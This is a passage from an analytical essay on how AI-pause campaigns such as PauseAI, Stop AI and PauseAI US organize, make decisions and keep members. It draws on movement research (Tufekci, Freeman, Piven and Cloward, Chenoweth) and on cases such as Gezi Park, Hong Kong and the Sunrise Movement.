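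Turnout alone doesn't show how many marchers returned. Suppose 240 of the 300 people who marched in February came back in November, as part of a crowd of 1,000. PauseAI would then have kept 80 percent of its February marchers, enough to form a base, and found 760 new ones. If only 30 had come back, a crowd of the same size would have included 970 new marchers, and PauseAI would have kept just 10 percent of those from February.

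PauseAI could find out how many people stay with fairly little effort. At its next march, stewards could ask every tenth person which protest was their first. With 100 answers, they could easily tell a crowd in which a quarter had marched before from one in which hardly anyone had. PauseAI France could publish the share of its paying members who renew. PauseAI UK could report how many of the September sign-ups did anything after three, six and twelve months, and how many of those had a regular task.

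The most important comparison is between people who joined in the September surge and people who joined in the quieter months before it. If the September recruits leave much sooner, the campaigns are beginning to show the weakness researchers associate with fast online growth. If both groups stay at similar rates, the main problem is still that too few people join. If both leave quickly, the problem is what happens to people after they join, however they heard about the campaigns.

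PauseAI could also use its backlog to test fairly whether attention from organizers keeps people involved. When it has more applicants than it can meet, it could draw lots to decide whom to meet first. Three ordinary months bring in 600 applicants. If half of them met an organizer at once and half waited six months, PauseAI could reliably detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent in the share still active at the end of the wait.

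## How movements without formal leaders take decisions, and how AI pause groups do

People who keep coming to marches still have to agree on what to do next. The American civil rights movement went from a bus boycott to sit-ins, freedom rides and community-wide campaigns in under ten years. Tufekci writes that movements that grew online often pull off one spectacular action and then cannot change tactics, negotiate over their demands or push for a particular policy. She attributes this "tactical freeze" to their lack of leaders and to digital tools, which let them form with so little planning that whoever turns up has to deal with each problem as it arises.

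### The offer at Gezi Park

In late May 2013, a small group of environmentalists camped in Gezi Park, in the center of Istanbul, to stop bulldozers from clearing it. The government wanted to rebuild an Ottoman barracks on the site. Police raided the camp at dawn with tear gas. While one Turkish news channel showed a documentary about penguins, pictures of the raids spread on Twitter, and by 1 June the crowds were so large that the police withdrew.

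The protesters held the park for two weeks. Tufekci, who interviewed people there, describes kitchens, libraries and clinics run by volunteers, where no money changed hands. Anyone who saw a job could do it, which worked well for tasks like making soup but badly when the whole group had to settle on one answer.

That question came from the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. On 12 June he met a group of artists, academics and others, but many people in the park did not accept them as their representatives. On the night of 13 June he met a second delegation, which included members of Taksim Solidarity, an alliance of more than a hundred organizations that had opposed the barracks from the start. He offered to halt the project until the courts had ruled on it and, if they ruled in his favor, to put it to a city vote.

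Taksim Solidarity could take this offer back to the park but had no authority to accept it. When the polling firm KONDA interviewed more than 4,000 people in the park that month, about 94 percent said they had come as ordinary citizens and not on behalf of any group. On 14 June, people in the park discussed the offer in open forums. Some wanted to declare victory and go home, some wanted to leave a symbolic tent behind, and others didn't trust Erdoğan. The forums had no agreed way to turn these opinions into a decision. Staying required no decision, so the occupation continued, and on 15 June Taksim Solidarity announced that the resistance would go on. Police cleared the park that evening.

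Over the following days, crowds tried to get back into the square beside the park, and police drove them off. Others held forums in neighborhood parks, much like those in Gezi, and attendance dwindled over the summer. The most striking new tactic came from one man, the performance artist Erdem Gündüz, who stood silently in the square for hours until people across Turkey began to copy him. The protesters still had ideas, but they were stuck on anything that required many of them to agree.

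Turning Erdoğan down may have been sensible. He had called the protesters looters, and he could have used the government's full resources to campaign in the city's vote. The protesters also had less than two days to reply, and few unions could ballot their members that fast. But a union's elected committee could have asked for another week or a written guarantee, and Erdoğan would have known that it spoke for the members. The government did not build the barracks in the years that followed, so the first campers got roughly what they wanted without anyone negotiating it.

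### Leaders whom nobody chose

The feminist Jo Freeman described a similar problem in "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", which began as a talk in 1970. She addressed women's groups that had rejected formal structure because they associated it with domination, and argued that any group that meets for long develops a structure anyway. If the members don't write down how they make decisions, the people who know the unwritten rules will decide. These are usually friends who also talk between meetings. They may work hard and mean well, but they were never elected, so the other members cannot vote them out.

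Freeman saw the same thing happen with the press. Journalists want somebody to quote, and if a movement won't choose a spokesperson, they pick one for it. Other women in the movement resented these "stars" but had no way to replace them. Today, whoever holds the password to a movement's largest social media account is in much the same position.

Her remedy was for groups to assign specific tasks to specific people democratically and hold them accountable to the group. She also wanted groups to spread and rotate authority and share information and resources widely. She thought unstructured groups were good for talking about one's life but poor at getting things done.

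The journalist Vincent Bevins writes that outsiders may decide what a leaderless protest was about. For *If We Burn* (2023), he interviewed more than 200 people about the mass protests of the 2010s. In Brazil, a small left-wing group, the Free Fare Movement (MPL), protested in June 2013 against a 20-centavo rise in São Paulo's bus fares. After police attacked one of its marches, more than a million people came out across the country, many of them angry about corruption or the cost of the World Cup. The authorities canceled the fare rise. The MPL didn't believe in leaders and didn't want to direct such a crowd, so it stepped back. Activists on the right later founded a group with a nearly identical acronym, MBL, and helped lead the protests for the impeachment of the left-wing president, Dilma Rousseff.

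A recession and a corruption scandal would have hurt Rousseff in any case. Bevins also chose countries where protests had grown big enough to topple or badly shake a government, so his cases don't show how smaller leaderless movements usually turn out. But Turkey is another example of outsiders filling the gap left by a lack of leaders. The Gezi protests had no leader, yet in 2022 a court sentenced the philanthropist Osman Kavala to life in prison for supposedly using them to try to overthrow the government.

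### Hong Kong and two defenses

The best evidence against Tufekci's view comes from Hong Kong. In 2019, protesters opposed a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. They posted ideas on LIHKG, an online forum where users vote posts up or down, and held polls on the messaging service Telegram. In June they besieged the legislature, and in August they staged sit-ins at the airport and formed a human chain across the city. In November they turned out for local elections, and pro-democracy candidates took control of 17 of the 18 district councils. They could also correct mistakes. After protesters at the airport tied up two men from the mainland and the pictures damaged the cause, others apologized publicly the next day.

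The movement was more organized than its reputation suggests. The Civil Human Rights Front, a coalition of established groups, called the biggest marches and applied for police permission. Many protesters had also learned from a 2014 occupation that ended in quarrels over tactics.

The online forums were much better at choosing the next action than at deciding when to stop. In September the city's leader, Carrie Lam, agreed to withdraw the bill, which was the first of the protesters' five demands. Their slogan was "Five demands, not one less", and nobody had the authority to settle for fewer. A better offer was probably never available, and the Chinese government imposed a harsh security law the following June. If the movement had had recognized leaders, they might simply have gone to prison sooner. Pause campaigners in London have much less to fear from the police, so they have less reason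 to do without leaders.

A crowd can change tactics if a few people try something and others copy it, but to answer an offer, it needs somebody whose answer the rest will accept.

The sociologist Francesca Polletta defends the long meetings that Freeman's readers often blame. In *Freedom Is an Endless Meeting* (2002), a history of participatory democracy in American movements, she argues that making decisions together helped groups come up with more ideas, made members feel bound by what they had agreed, and taught inexperienced people to lead. Where such groups fell apart, she mostly blames the habit of treating fellow members as friends. Friends don't think they need rules, and newcomers rarely become friends quickly enough to be heard. Her diagnosis is close to Freeman's, but it gives groups a reason to keep their meetings and make them easier to join.

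Rodrigo Nunes, a Brazilian philosopher, rejects the choice between having leaders and having none. In *Neither Vertical nor Horizontal* (2021), he argues that anyone whose initiative others follow is leading for as long as they follow it. He thinks a healthy movement has many such people, along with some tightly run organizations that can do what a loose network can't. This describes Hong Kong well but is less helpful for a case like Gezi, where nobody could have persuaded the crowd to leave the park, even though several people could have led it into a new protest.

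### PauseAI's new structure

PauseAI was never as loosely organized as the camp at Gezi. An old list of its volunteer teams shows a leader for each of the 16, with duties ranging from lobbying to moderating the chat server. Only ten people filled these posts, and four of them led ten of the teams. Meindertsma, the founder, led both the team that raised money and the team that decided who received small grants.

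A leadership team of about twenty people set the overall direction. According to da Rui and Fournes, different members came to different meetings, and much of the decision-making happened on a sprawling Discord server. Freeman would have expected the people who came to everything to have the most influence, whatever their titles.

That changed after December 2025, when PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* announced that the director of the French branch would take over the whole organization. He now runs it with an organizing director and a communications director. These three executives are responsible for setting strategy and allocating resources. A board that includes Meindertsma approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes, but stays out of daily business.

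| Matter | Earlier arrangement | Arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy | A leadership team of about twenty | Three executives, with the board's approval |
| Strategy within a country | The national group | The national branch, within shared documents that it may not contradict |
| Important press requests | A volunteer press team | The communications director |
| New local groups | A volunteer team helped people to start them | The national branch or the organizing director approves them |
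| Senior volunteers' views | Some sat on the leadership team | They advise through a council |

The three executives clearly gained power. Most of the twenty lost a direct say over strategy, though some may now sit on the advisory council. Ordinary volunteers probably lost less than it seems, because a newcomer had little chance of influencing twenty people on a busy chat server. They may even have benefited, since they can now tell whom to ask.

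The independence of the national branches is harder to judge. In its charter of 26 March, PauseAI (2026) describes itself as a federation and promises to respect the "sovereignty" of its groups. Da Rui and Fournes compare the branches to the arms of an octopus, which contain most of its neurons and can act without waiting for the brain. The branches do decide most things for themselves, but they use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organization can revoke. The central organization is also taking control of the web domains and social media accounts they rely on. A branch that fell out with it could quickly lose its name, website and followers. Da Rui and Fournes say the purpose of this power is to keep the movement's values from drifting as it grows, not to micromanage anyone.

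Funders also have influence, even without a vote, because the three executives need salaries. When a commenter asked how PauseAI was telling its volunteers about the shortage of money, Fournes replied that he was trying to be open without alarming them. He expected a large donation to pay for two more months, and said PauseAI would return to being run by volunteers if its money was about to run out.

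### Whether organizers would recommend central control

Organizing theory supports part of this arrangement, the combination of a fixed demand with local freedom over tactics. The organizers Han describes let volunteers choose how to pursue a goal the group has already set, and Obama's neighborhood teams had no say over his policies. PauseAI's branches have used their freedom well. The French branch designed its own campaign around a G7 summit and prepared it for other branches to copy, and the central organization is considering adopting the British branch's volunteer platform everywhere. Many of the new ideas come from people outside the central leadership, as Polletta and Nunes would expect.

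Branches also discuss ideas with each other. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's article, a director of PauseAI Australia recalls that a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines that would consider companies' contributions to catastrophic risk. He liked the idea and raised it at a meeting of national representatives. Within minutes, someone with experience of climate campaigns warned that companies could set up a sham version, as polluters had done with green labels. Tufekci thinks online movements miss out on this kind of practice in making decisions together. This is only one anecdote, though, and the meeting was discussing a proposal, not choosing PauseAI's strategy.

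Organizing theorists would be less satisfied with PauseAI's accountability. In *Why David Sometimes Wins* (2009), Ganz asks why Chavez's farm workers succeeded where richer unions had failed. He credits a leadership team whose members had varied backgrounds, argued regularly, could act on what they decided and depended on the workers for support. In the late 1970s Chavez concentrated power in himself and drove out experienced organizers, and the union declined. PauseAI's executives can act on what they decide, but the three of them have a narrower range of experience than a group of twenty would, and the organization depends more on grants than on its members, except in the French branch, which has paying members.

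By Freeman's standards, PauseAI has improved by giving each executive defined tasks and following the rule that if something "is not written down, it does not exist". But fewer people share authority than before. The executives answer to a board, and Da Rui and Fournes mention no vote by which members or branches could replace the executives or the board. PauseAI could fix much of this without losing speed by letting the branches elect two or three board members and hear appeals before it revokes a licence.

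Speed was a good reason for the change. In September 2026, about a week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Fournes's appeal *Crunch Time is Now* asked people to "drop everything" for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. It asked Americans to press for a treaty between Trump and Xi, and Britons to press for a summit hosted by Britain. Twenty people with irregular attendance might have taken a week just to agree on the wording. But anybody can write a forum post in an evening, so the appeal is only slight evidence that the new structure works.

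### Civil disobedience and the break at Stop AI

Reichstadter, one of the members PauseAI lost in its disagreement over civil disobedience, had led its Mass Mobilization team, which helped people start local groups. PauseAI counts damage to property as violence and does not let volunteers trespass or block doors. *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*, a forum post that quotes The Atlantic at length, explains that Kirchner and others met on PauseAI's Discord server and found this approach too timid. They took their tactics from Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), which includes sit-ins and deliberately seeking imprisonment.

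The separation settled the question of tactics fairly well, because people who want to risk arrest can join Stop AI and the rest can stay in PauseAI. But outsiders still confuse the two groups. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* argues that blockading an AI company's office makes campaigners look like caricatures, although PauseAI forbids its volunteers to blockade offices. In April 2026, after somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home, PauseAI said that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public server, none of them an explicit call to violence. Goldman reports that Elmore was on her way to meet members of Congress when the questions began, and that her American group didn't use that server but had its own channels.

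Stop AI then had its own crisis. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI (2025) named Reichstadter, Kirchner and Derek Allen as co-founders. According to UnHerd, Reichstadter left in August amid internal disputes, but Stop AI says it removed him. On 28 October the group elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as its leader. Hall and some others wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did.

Most public information about the next few weeks comes from Stop AI's own members. Two of them told The Atlantic that on Sunday 16 November Kirchner quarreled with the others over the wording for a demonstration and walked out, saying he would go ahead with his own idea. Hall says that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him when Hall refused. By Hall's account, Kirchner apologized the next day but said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members called the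 police and excluded him from the group. When he missed a court hearing and they found his apartment empty, they warned the police again and alerted AI companies. On Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

The Atlantic's reporter could not reach Kirchner, and he was still missing the following April, so his side is unknown. Transformer reported that, according to Stop AI, the member Kirchner allegedly assaulted had stopped him from trying to buy weapons, but Hall told The Atlantic only that he was worried about what Kirchner might spend the money on.

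If the members' account is right, Stop AI could make decisions quickly. In less than a week, under an elected leader whom everyone could identify, it refused a founder money, expelled him and reported him to the police. The difficulty was that the founder, Kirchner, had lost an argument about the group's message and would not accept the result. Freeman would have pointed out that an election doesn't give a new leader a founder's standing. But friends also describe Kirchner as under terrible strain and afraid that AI would kill his sister, which no voting procedure would have fixed. By April 2026 the group had replaced its single leader with five.

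### PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US have been quarreling for longer, over tone. Elmore uses social media to tell AI company employees and people friendly with them that they are doing wrong. One campaigner who attended a conference alongside Anthropic employees complains that she compared him to a defender of slavery. She has also called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company staff. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after the attacks on Altman and his home, takes a different line.

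Around September 2026, Fournes emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "disendorses" the current leadership of PauseAI US. The LessWrong forum post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* drew a long argument about his reasons. Fournes wrote that PauseAI would keep criticizing harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which he thought conflicted with nonviolence. Several readers who disliked Elmore's posts still found this rule odd, because they considered people's actions the best evidence of their character. Others were relieved, including one who had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed that PauseAI approved of Elmore's approach. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change its name.

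Elmore also has defenders. The host of the podcast *Doom Debates* thinks that she sometimes judges people without giving enough reasons, but that her bluntness makes it easier for others to speak frankly. PauseAI US's development director, Alvaro Cuba, had written that summer that people who announce on Twitter that they have joined an AI company get almost nothing but praise, so some criticism is useful. Another employee said that the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts, not Elmore's posts.

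PauseAI could not settle the matter by itself, because PauseAI US had registered in California as a separate nonprofit in January 2024, more than two years before PauseAI adopted its charter. A licence that PauseAI can revoke should make it easier to end a similar dispute with a newer branch, but it doesn't seem to have given PauseAI control over the American group's name. PauseAI had also blurred the distinction between the two groups by still listing Elmore on its website among the leaders of its national chapters after Fournes took over. This makes it hard for journalists to tell the groups apart, and PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson* introduced Elmore simply as the executive director of PauseAI.

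Elmore is close to what Freeman meant by a star. A PauseAI volunteer in Manchester has no vote on whether she should represent the cause, but has to answer for what she posts. Her supporters likewise had no vote on Fournes's email. The email also left American volunteers in an awkward position. Fournes told them he looked forward to working with people in the United States, but gave them no obvious group to join in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

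One reader proposed that a donor broker a deal in which Elmore would give the name PauseAI US to the international organization and found a new group with a blunter name. That might suit both sides. Da Rui and Fournes already believe, following the activist Bill Moyer, that a movement needs different groups for different jobs. Moyer's reformers work inside institutions, his rebels force an issue onto the agenda, and his change agents organize the public, which is the role PauseAI has chosen. But this division of labor is much less useful if legislators can't tell which group they are dealing with.

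### How much to say about extinction

A third dispute is within PauseAI itself. The commenter who challenged da Rui and Fournes's account of the assembly in February 2026 also complained that PauseAI's representative didn't mention extinction in a speech at the march beforehand. The commenter had noticed the same omission in British campaigns to contact members of Parliament. This person supported coalitions and expected other groups to raise other concerns, but wanted PauseAI to use its own speech to raise its main concern. The commenter acknowledged that PauseAI's written positions do mention a threat to human existence. A volunteer in Australia, where the branch always tries to bring the conversation back to extinction, replied that a colleague would raise the matter at an international meeting.

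If the commenter described it correctly, the assembly shows how a movement can appear to take a decision without taking one. Somebody combined the worries from every table into one long list, which is not a decision. The organizing groups had chosen the demand for a pause beforehand, and the commenter did not know how. One participant could have missed people changing their minds at another table, so da Rui and Fournes may be partly right that the assembly won people over. Counting hands at the start and end would have shown whether it did.

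Critics also disagree about how broad the movement should be. The one who objects to blockades thinks it is a mistake to unite everyone who opposes AI companies, whatever their reasons. A reader of the LessWrong post worried that requiring members to be concerned about extinction would drive away people who fear mass unemployment or surveillance. PauseAI tries to satisfy both. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" begins with employment and moves on to catastrophe, while its leaders avoid any association with general hostility to technology.

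Fournes argues that a precise demand protects PauseAI, because politicians and companies will find it harder to capture a movement that formed around one. Brazil's Free Fare Movement also had a very precise demand and still lost control of the crowd, so precision may not be enough protection. However, that movement won within weeks and had nothing left to ask for, whereas PauseAI would spend years pursuing a treaty. PauseAI's executives can decide what their own speakers say about extinction, but not what the groups they march with say, so this dispute will probably return with every new coalition.

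### Who could accept an offer

The pause campaigns have not faced an offer like Erdoğan's, but a politician has suggested a partial concession. Da Rui and Fournes report that after PauseAI's conference in Brussels, Brando Benifei suggested moving the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI toward conditional limits on development above certain levels of capability. Benifei helped to steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, so his suggestion carries some weight, but such limits would fall well short of a worldwide pause. If his suggestion became a formal proposal, PauseAI's executives could decide within days whether to support it and explain their decision to the branches. PauseAI is therefore much better placed to respond to an offer than the people in Gezi Park were.

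The campaigns do not all make the same demands. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, Stop the AI Race wants companies to promise to pause if their rivals do, and Irreplaceable wants a say and a stake as well as a slowdown. A government could satisfy one group and then cite its approval when rejecting the others' demands. This need not be a disaster, since legislators deal with divided lobbies all the time, but it would let them choose the demand that is easiest to meet.

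One reader advised da Rui and Fournes to make it very easy for outsiders to see who has the authority to make demands. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI Germany, replied that German policymakers can already contact a named lobbyist, who works closely with ControlAI. Groups in other countries could do the same. The groups could also agree in advance on the weakest measure that all of them would support. The organizers of the February march agreed on one demand before it began, but agreeing on a minimum would be harder because they would have to tell their supporters what they were prepared to give up.

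## Whether formal organization keeps a movement alive

A minimum demand is useful only if the campaigns still exist when a government makes an offer, and if somebody is there years later to object when the government breaks its promise. Organizers like Han and Ganz would say trained leaders and local chapters serve this purpose. Other researchers think building an organization uses up the short time in which protest gets results.

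Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a movement to last. It can mean that the organization survives, that its participants remain active, or that its gains last, and one can happen without the others. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which ran much of Freedom Summer, had nearly disappeared by the early 1970s, but many of that summer's volunteers were still active in the 1980s. The campaign for a nuclear freeze merged with an older peace group in 1987. That December the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning a class of missiles. The treaty stayed in force until 2019, but how much credit the campaign deserves for it is debatable.

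For a pause campaign, policy gains matter most. An office and a loyal membership are worth having if they help win or keep a treaty, but a group can easily start treating its own survival as the goal.

### The case against building organizations

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made the best-known case against organization-building in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). P2P Foundation's *Social mobilization vs. the power of disruption* lists the four American movements they studied: the unemployed workers of the early Depression, the industrial strikers of the later 1930s, the southern civil rights movement, and the National Welfare Rights Organization. According to Phenomenal World's (2020) introduction to an interview with Piven, they concluded that disruption, not mass organization, has won most of what American movements have gained.

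1. Poor people have little money and few votes that politicians need, so ordinary politics gets them very little.
2. They can still cause trouble by withdrawing their cooperation, for example by striking, refusing to pay rent or rioting.
3. They seldom do so, because it takes a shock such as a depression to make large numbers of people defy the rules, and these periods are short.
4. Officials make concessions to restore order, and they stop once order returns.
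5. Organizers who spend such a period signing up members therefore waste it. They also need money and access to keep the organization going, and officials and donors prefer to give these to groups that keep their members calm.

Piven and Cloward advised organizers to spread defiance while it lasted and win whatever concessions they could. The movement would then fade, but Piven and Cloward thought it would fade whatever organizers did.

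Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward had taken part in the welfare rights movement themselves. In 1966 they estimated that for every person on welfare, at least one more was eligible but not receiving it. They proposed enrolling them all, until the cost forced the federal government to guarantee everyone an income. George Wiley, a chemist who had left his university for the civil rights movement, liked the idea but wanted a national organization of welfare recipients. Its local groups, mostly of Black mothers, sat in at welfare offices until officials paid special grants for things like furniture and winter coats. People joined to get the grants, and by about 1969 more than 20,000 families were paying dues. States then replaced the special grants with flat payments, which left the groups with little to offer new members. The national leaders spent more and more time lobbying and raising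 money, and the organization closed in 1975.

Meanwhile, the number of families on the main welfare program rose from about 750,000 in 1960 to about 3 million in 1972. Even at its peak, the organization's membership equaled only about 1 percent of that increase. Piven and Cloward attribute most of the growth to unrest in the cities, and believe the organization would have done more good by sending its people to sign others up for welfare.

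Critics soon replied. Roach and Roach (1978), in *Mobilizing the Poor*, reexamined the same organization's failure and in their subtitle called Piven and Cloward's strategy a "road to a dead end". On the labor case, Massad points out in *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* that there were very few strikes when Congress recognized workers' right to organize in Section 7a in 1933, so the provision can hardly have been a response to them. Piven and Cloward have a better example in the stronger labor law of 1935, which came after a year of large and violent strikes.

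Much of what looks like spontaneous defiance also had organizers behind it. Rosa Parks was the secretary of her local NAACP branch when she refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery. Many poor families got onto the welfare rolls because lawyers from formal organizations had persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down rules that kept them off.

Piven and Cloward's account is weakest on how long gains last. In 1996 Congress abolished the program that welfare recipients had fought to get onto, and no organization of recipients was large enough to resist much. The labor law of 1935, which unions have defended, is still in force, though Congress weakened it in 1947. Piven and Cloward could answer that unions survived because industrial workers could stop production, which welfare mothers could not, and that thirty years of benefits were worth having.

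Piven and Cloward's advice is hard for a pause campaign to follow, because most of its supporters don't do work that AI companies depend on. If every PauseAI volunteer stayed home from work, the companies would lose nothing. Engineers at those companies and the electricians who wire data centers could cause real disruption, but few of them belong to the campaigns. A group that can't cause disruption gives up much less by spending its time on members. But Piven and Cloward's point about short opportunities still applies, because no one can say when the campaigns will see another surge like the one in September 2026.

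### Combining a surge with training

In *This Is an Uprising* (2016), Mark and Paul Engler, brothers who write about and train activists, contrast the mass disruption that Piven describes with the patient work of Saul Alinsky, who built community organizations in Chicago out of churches and neighborhood clubs. They propose a hybrid, often called momentum organizing, to get the benefits of both. One of their main models is Otpor, the Serbian student group that helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000.

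In their model, a small founding group first writes down the movement's goal, its story and the tactics it allows. It teaches this plan at large trainings, and attendees go home and start local groups that can act without asking permission. A trigger event, such as a scandal or a disaster, then makes many people suddenly care. The local groups respond with bigger and riskier protests, which bring in newcomers. In the last step, absorption, the movement trains the newcomers quickly enough that they can start their own groups before they lose interest.

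Mobilizing turns into organizing when a movement absorbs the people it has mobilized. Joy Cushman, in her response to Han's book in the collection by Stepick and colleagues, writes that leaders who suddenly have many volunteers must choose whether to trust them with real responsibility. Leaders who don't will probably gain little more than a longer email list.

The model doesn't explain much of what happens after the surge. Otpor began with about a dozen students in 1998 and had tens of thousands of members two years later. After Milošević fell, it became a political party, won less than 2 percent of the vote in 2003 and merged into another party. Serbians kept the right to vote their leaders out, at least for some years, but Otpor did not last. Local groups can follow a written plan to pursue a goal, but the plan won't help them decide what to do once they have reached that goal or events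 have made it obsolete.

### The Sunrise Movement

The Sunrise Movement, an American youth climate group, is a test of the hybrid because Momentum, a training institute that teaches it, supported Sunrise in its first years. Sunrise started with twelve young people, according to *Understanding Sunrise, Part 2* by Jaye and Lawrence (2022), who were among them. In 2018 more than 70 young adults moved into eight shared houses in five swing states for three or six months, on very little money, to make climate change an issue in the midterm elections. That November, a Sunrise sit-in at the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, made the Green New Deal famous. Sunrise eventually drew tens of thousands of young people into its local groups, according to Leading Change Network's *Lessons, explorations, and challenges in structure from the Sunrise Movement*.

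So far, the Englers' theory has worked as intended. A trained core caused a surge, and many of the inexperienced people who joined, particularly those who lived in the houses, became leaders who stayed for years.

The trouble was over who made decisions. According to Lawrence and Jaye's *Understanding Sunrise*, trainers told new volunteers that local groups were fully autonomous, which was true but "contained a lie of omission". A steering committee of about ten people, seven of them founders, controlled the money, the message and the national campaigns. Its members suspected that left-wing volunteers would object, so they said little about it. As volunteers became more involved, they noticed and asked for a say, which the committee didn't want to give them.

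Sunrise's success made this problem harder to fix. Donors were eager to help, and the paid staff grew from a dozen in 2018 to more than 100 in 2020. Residents of the shared houses saw salaried staff doing much the same work and began to feel exploited. Sunrise closed the program. Staff formed a union, managers took management classes, and negotiations between the two took up time that had once gone to volunteers. When critics inside the movement proposed giving members more power, the leaders set up committees to study the question. They feared that real member control would cause chaos just when Congress might pass a climate law.

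Congress passed a climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. Lawrence and Jaye call it Sunrise's biggest legislative victory, and they call the decline of Sunrise's ranks along the way its biggest loss. In 2025 a new Congress ended many of the law's clean energy tax credits early. Sunrise still exists and was a partner in Irreplaceable's walkout. It has therefore done best at keeping the organization alive, which is the least important kind of staying power.

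Lawrence and Jaye hypothesize that members stay for years only if they are the final authority, with elected leaders and regular open debates about strategy. This needs testing, because Sunrise's decline has other plausible causes. In *Understanding Sunrise, Part 1*, Lawrence (2022) dates the movement's high point to Bernie Sanders's victory in the Nevada caucus in February 2020. Within weeks, Sanders was losing the nomination and the pandemic had made it impossible to hold rallies or live in crowded houses. The Democratic Socialists of America, which elects its leaders at conventions, also lost members during Joe Biden's presidency, though it grew again after Donald Trump's re-election. Internal democracy evidently doesn't prevent an organization from losing members, but it may help it recover.

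Sunrise also drew on a narrow base. Drawing on dozens of interviews with members, two friendly critics in The Wire Science describe the membership as largely affluent, highly educated and metropolitan. Lawrence and Jaye accept the related criticism that Sunrise concentrated on federal campaigns and did too little local organizing to build lasting power. A plan that a dozen like-minded founders write in advance tends to attract people like them. PauseAI Germany could end up with a similarly narrow base, since it looks for some of its local leaders in AI safety and effective altruism groups.

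PauseAI, with its free local groups and its few grant-funded executives, now resembles Sunrise in several ways. PauseAI has been much more open about who decides what, so its volunteers are less likely to feel deceived, but they have no more formal power to replace their leaders than Sunrise's had. Sunrise's paid staff also became a source of conflict once there were a hundred of them. PauseAI can hardly afford so many staff at present, but the tenfold increase in funding that Fournes has asked for might lead to the same problem.

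### Falling success rates since 2010

One movement can't show whether digital organizing makes movements in general less effective. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) covers 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leader or win independence for a territory. Among those that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded. But nonviolent campaigns have succeeded much less often since 2010.

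| Nonviolent campaigns | Before 2010 | 2010 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that succeeded | Above 40 percent from the 1960s on, and as high as 65 percent in the 1990s | Less than 34 percent |
| Average share of the population taking part at the peak | 2.7 percent in the 1990s | 1.3 percent |
| Share with a violent fringe | 30 to 35 percent from the 1970s on | More than half |
| New campaigns in a decade | 60 at most | 96 |

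Chenoweth gives four reasons, all of them changes in the movements. Campaigns have become smaller, and more of them tolerate violence on their fringes. They rely too heavily on demonstrations and neglect tactics that put more pressure on a government, such as general strikes. They also rely more on social media, which helps them gather a crowd at short notice but leaves them less able to plan, negotiate or build on a victory. The last reason is close to Tufekci's argument, and Chenoweth cites her for part of it.

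Governments may have changed as well. In an earlier explanation, reported by Waging Nonviolence (2017), Chenoweth gave more weight to rulers' cleverer methods, such as infiltrating and dividing movements. In 2020 Chenoweth still accepted that governments may have become better at anticipating and suppressing protest, but found the changes in the movements a more convincing explanation. Chenoweth saw little historical support for two other explanations, that movements now face more entrenched governments and that the United States has stopped promoting democracy abroad. Many governments seem entrenched until a movement topples them. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025) emphasizes other obstacles that don't depend on how a movement recruits, including repression, polarized voters who won't join a broad coalition, and poor relations between activists and political parties.

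The timing fits the social media explanation, but also several others. Violent campaigns also did worse, succeeding only 8 percent of the time after 2010, and Facebook can hardly be the main reason for that. Something that affected both kinds of campaign, such as better surveillance, may have contributed. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded twice as often as violent ones over the whole period, but four times as often since 2010. One wouldn't expect this if digital tools had harmed only nonviolent campaigns, although armed groups had been doing steadily worse since the 1970s for separate reasons.

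The larger number of campaigns could also have lowered the success rate. Suppose that 60 campaigns start in one decade and half of them succeed. In the next decade, social media makes it easier to start a campaign, so 36 weaker ones join another 60 just like the first, and all 36 fail. The success rate drops from 50 to 31 percent, and the average campaign gets smaller. In this example, digital tools lower the success rate only by letting more people try, without making any movement less capable. The campaign counts are roughly the real ones for the 2000s and 2010s, but the success rates are invented.

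Chenoweth counts a campaign as successful if it reaches its goal within a year of its peak. By this standard the 2011 Egyptian uprising succeeded, although the army took power again two years later. The data therefore measure whether a movement wins quickly, not whether its gains last. They also leave out the thousands of campaigns for policy changes, such as an AI pause. Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, the Nonviolent Action Lab, now reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. Because that figure covers only democracy movements, it doesn't show that the success rate has fallen further from 34 percent.

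The claim that organization helps has better support. A review for Norad, the Norwegian aid agency, lists a base in existing organizational networks among the factors that help mass movements achieve their aims. The nuclear freeze campaign shows how such networks can help a movement grow quickly. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recounts how the campaign went from a four-page proposal in 1980 to a million people in Central Park in 1982, without the internet. It started with ballot questions in three Massachusetts state senate districts, and religious groups, above all the Catholic bishops, became its most important supporters. A movement that works through existing organizations can be both fast and organized, which is presumably why Irreplaceable started with partners.

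Movements without a formal organization still win sometimes. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes the youth protests that toppled governments in Nepal and Madagascar in 2025. Activists in Nepal used Discord to choose an interim government, while in Madagascar the army ended up in power. Chenoweth and Cebul think leaderless movements spread fast but have trouble controlling violence and keeping promises made in negotiations.

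### Local groups after the 2016 election

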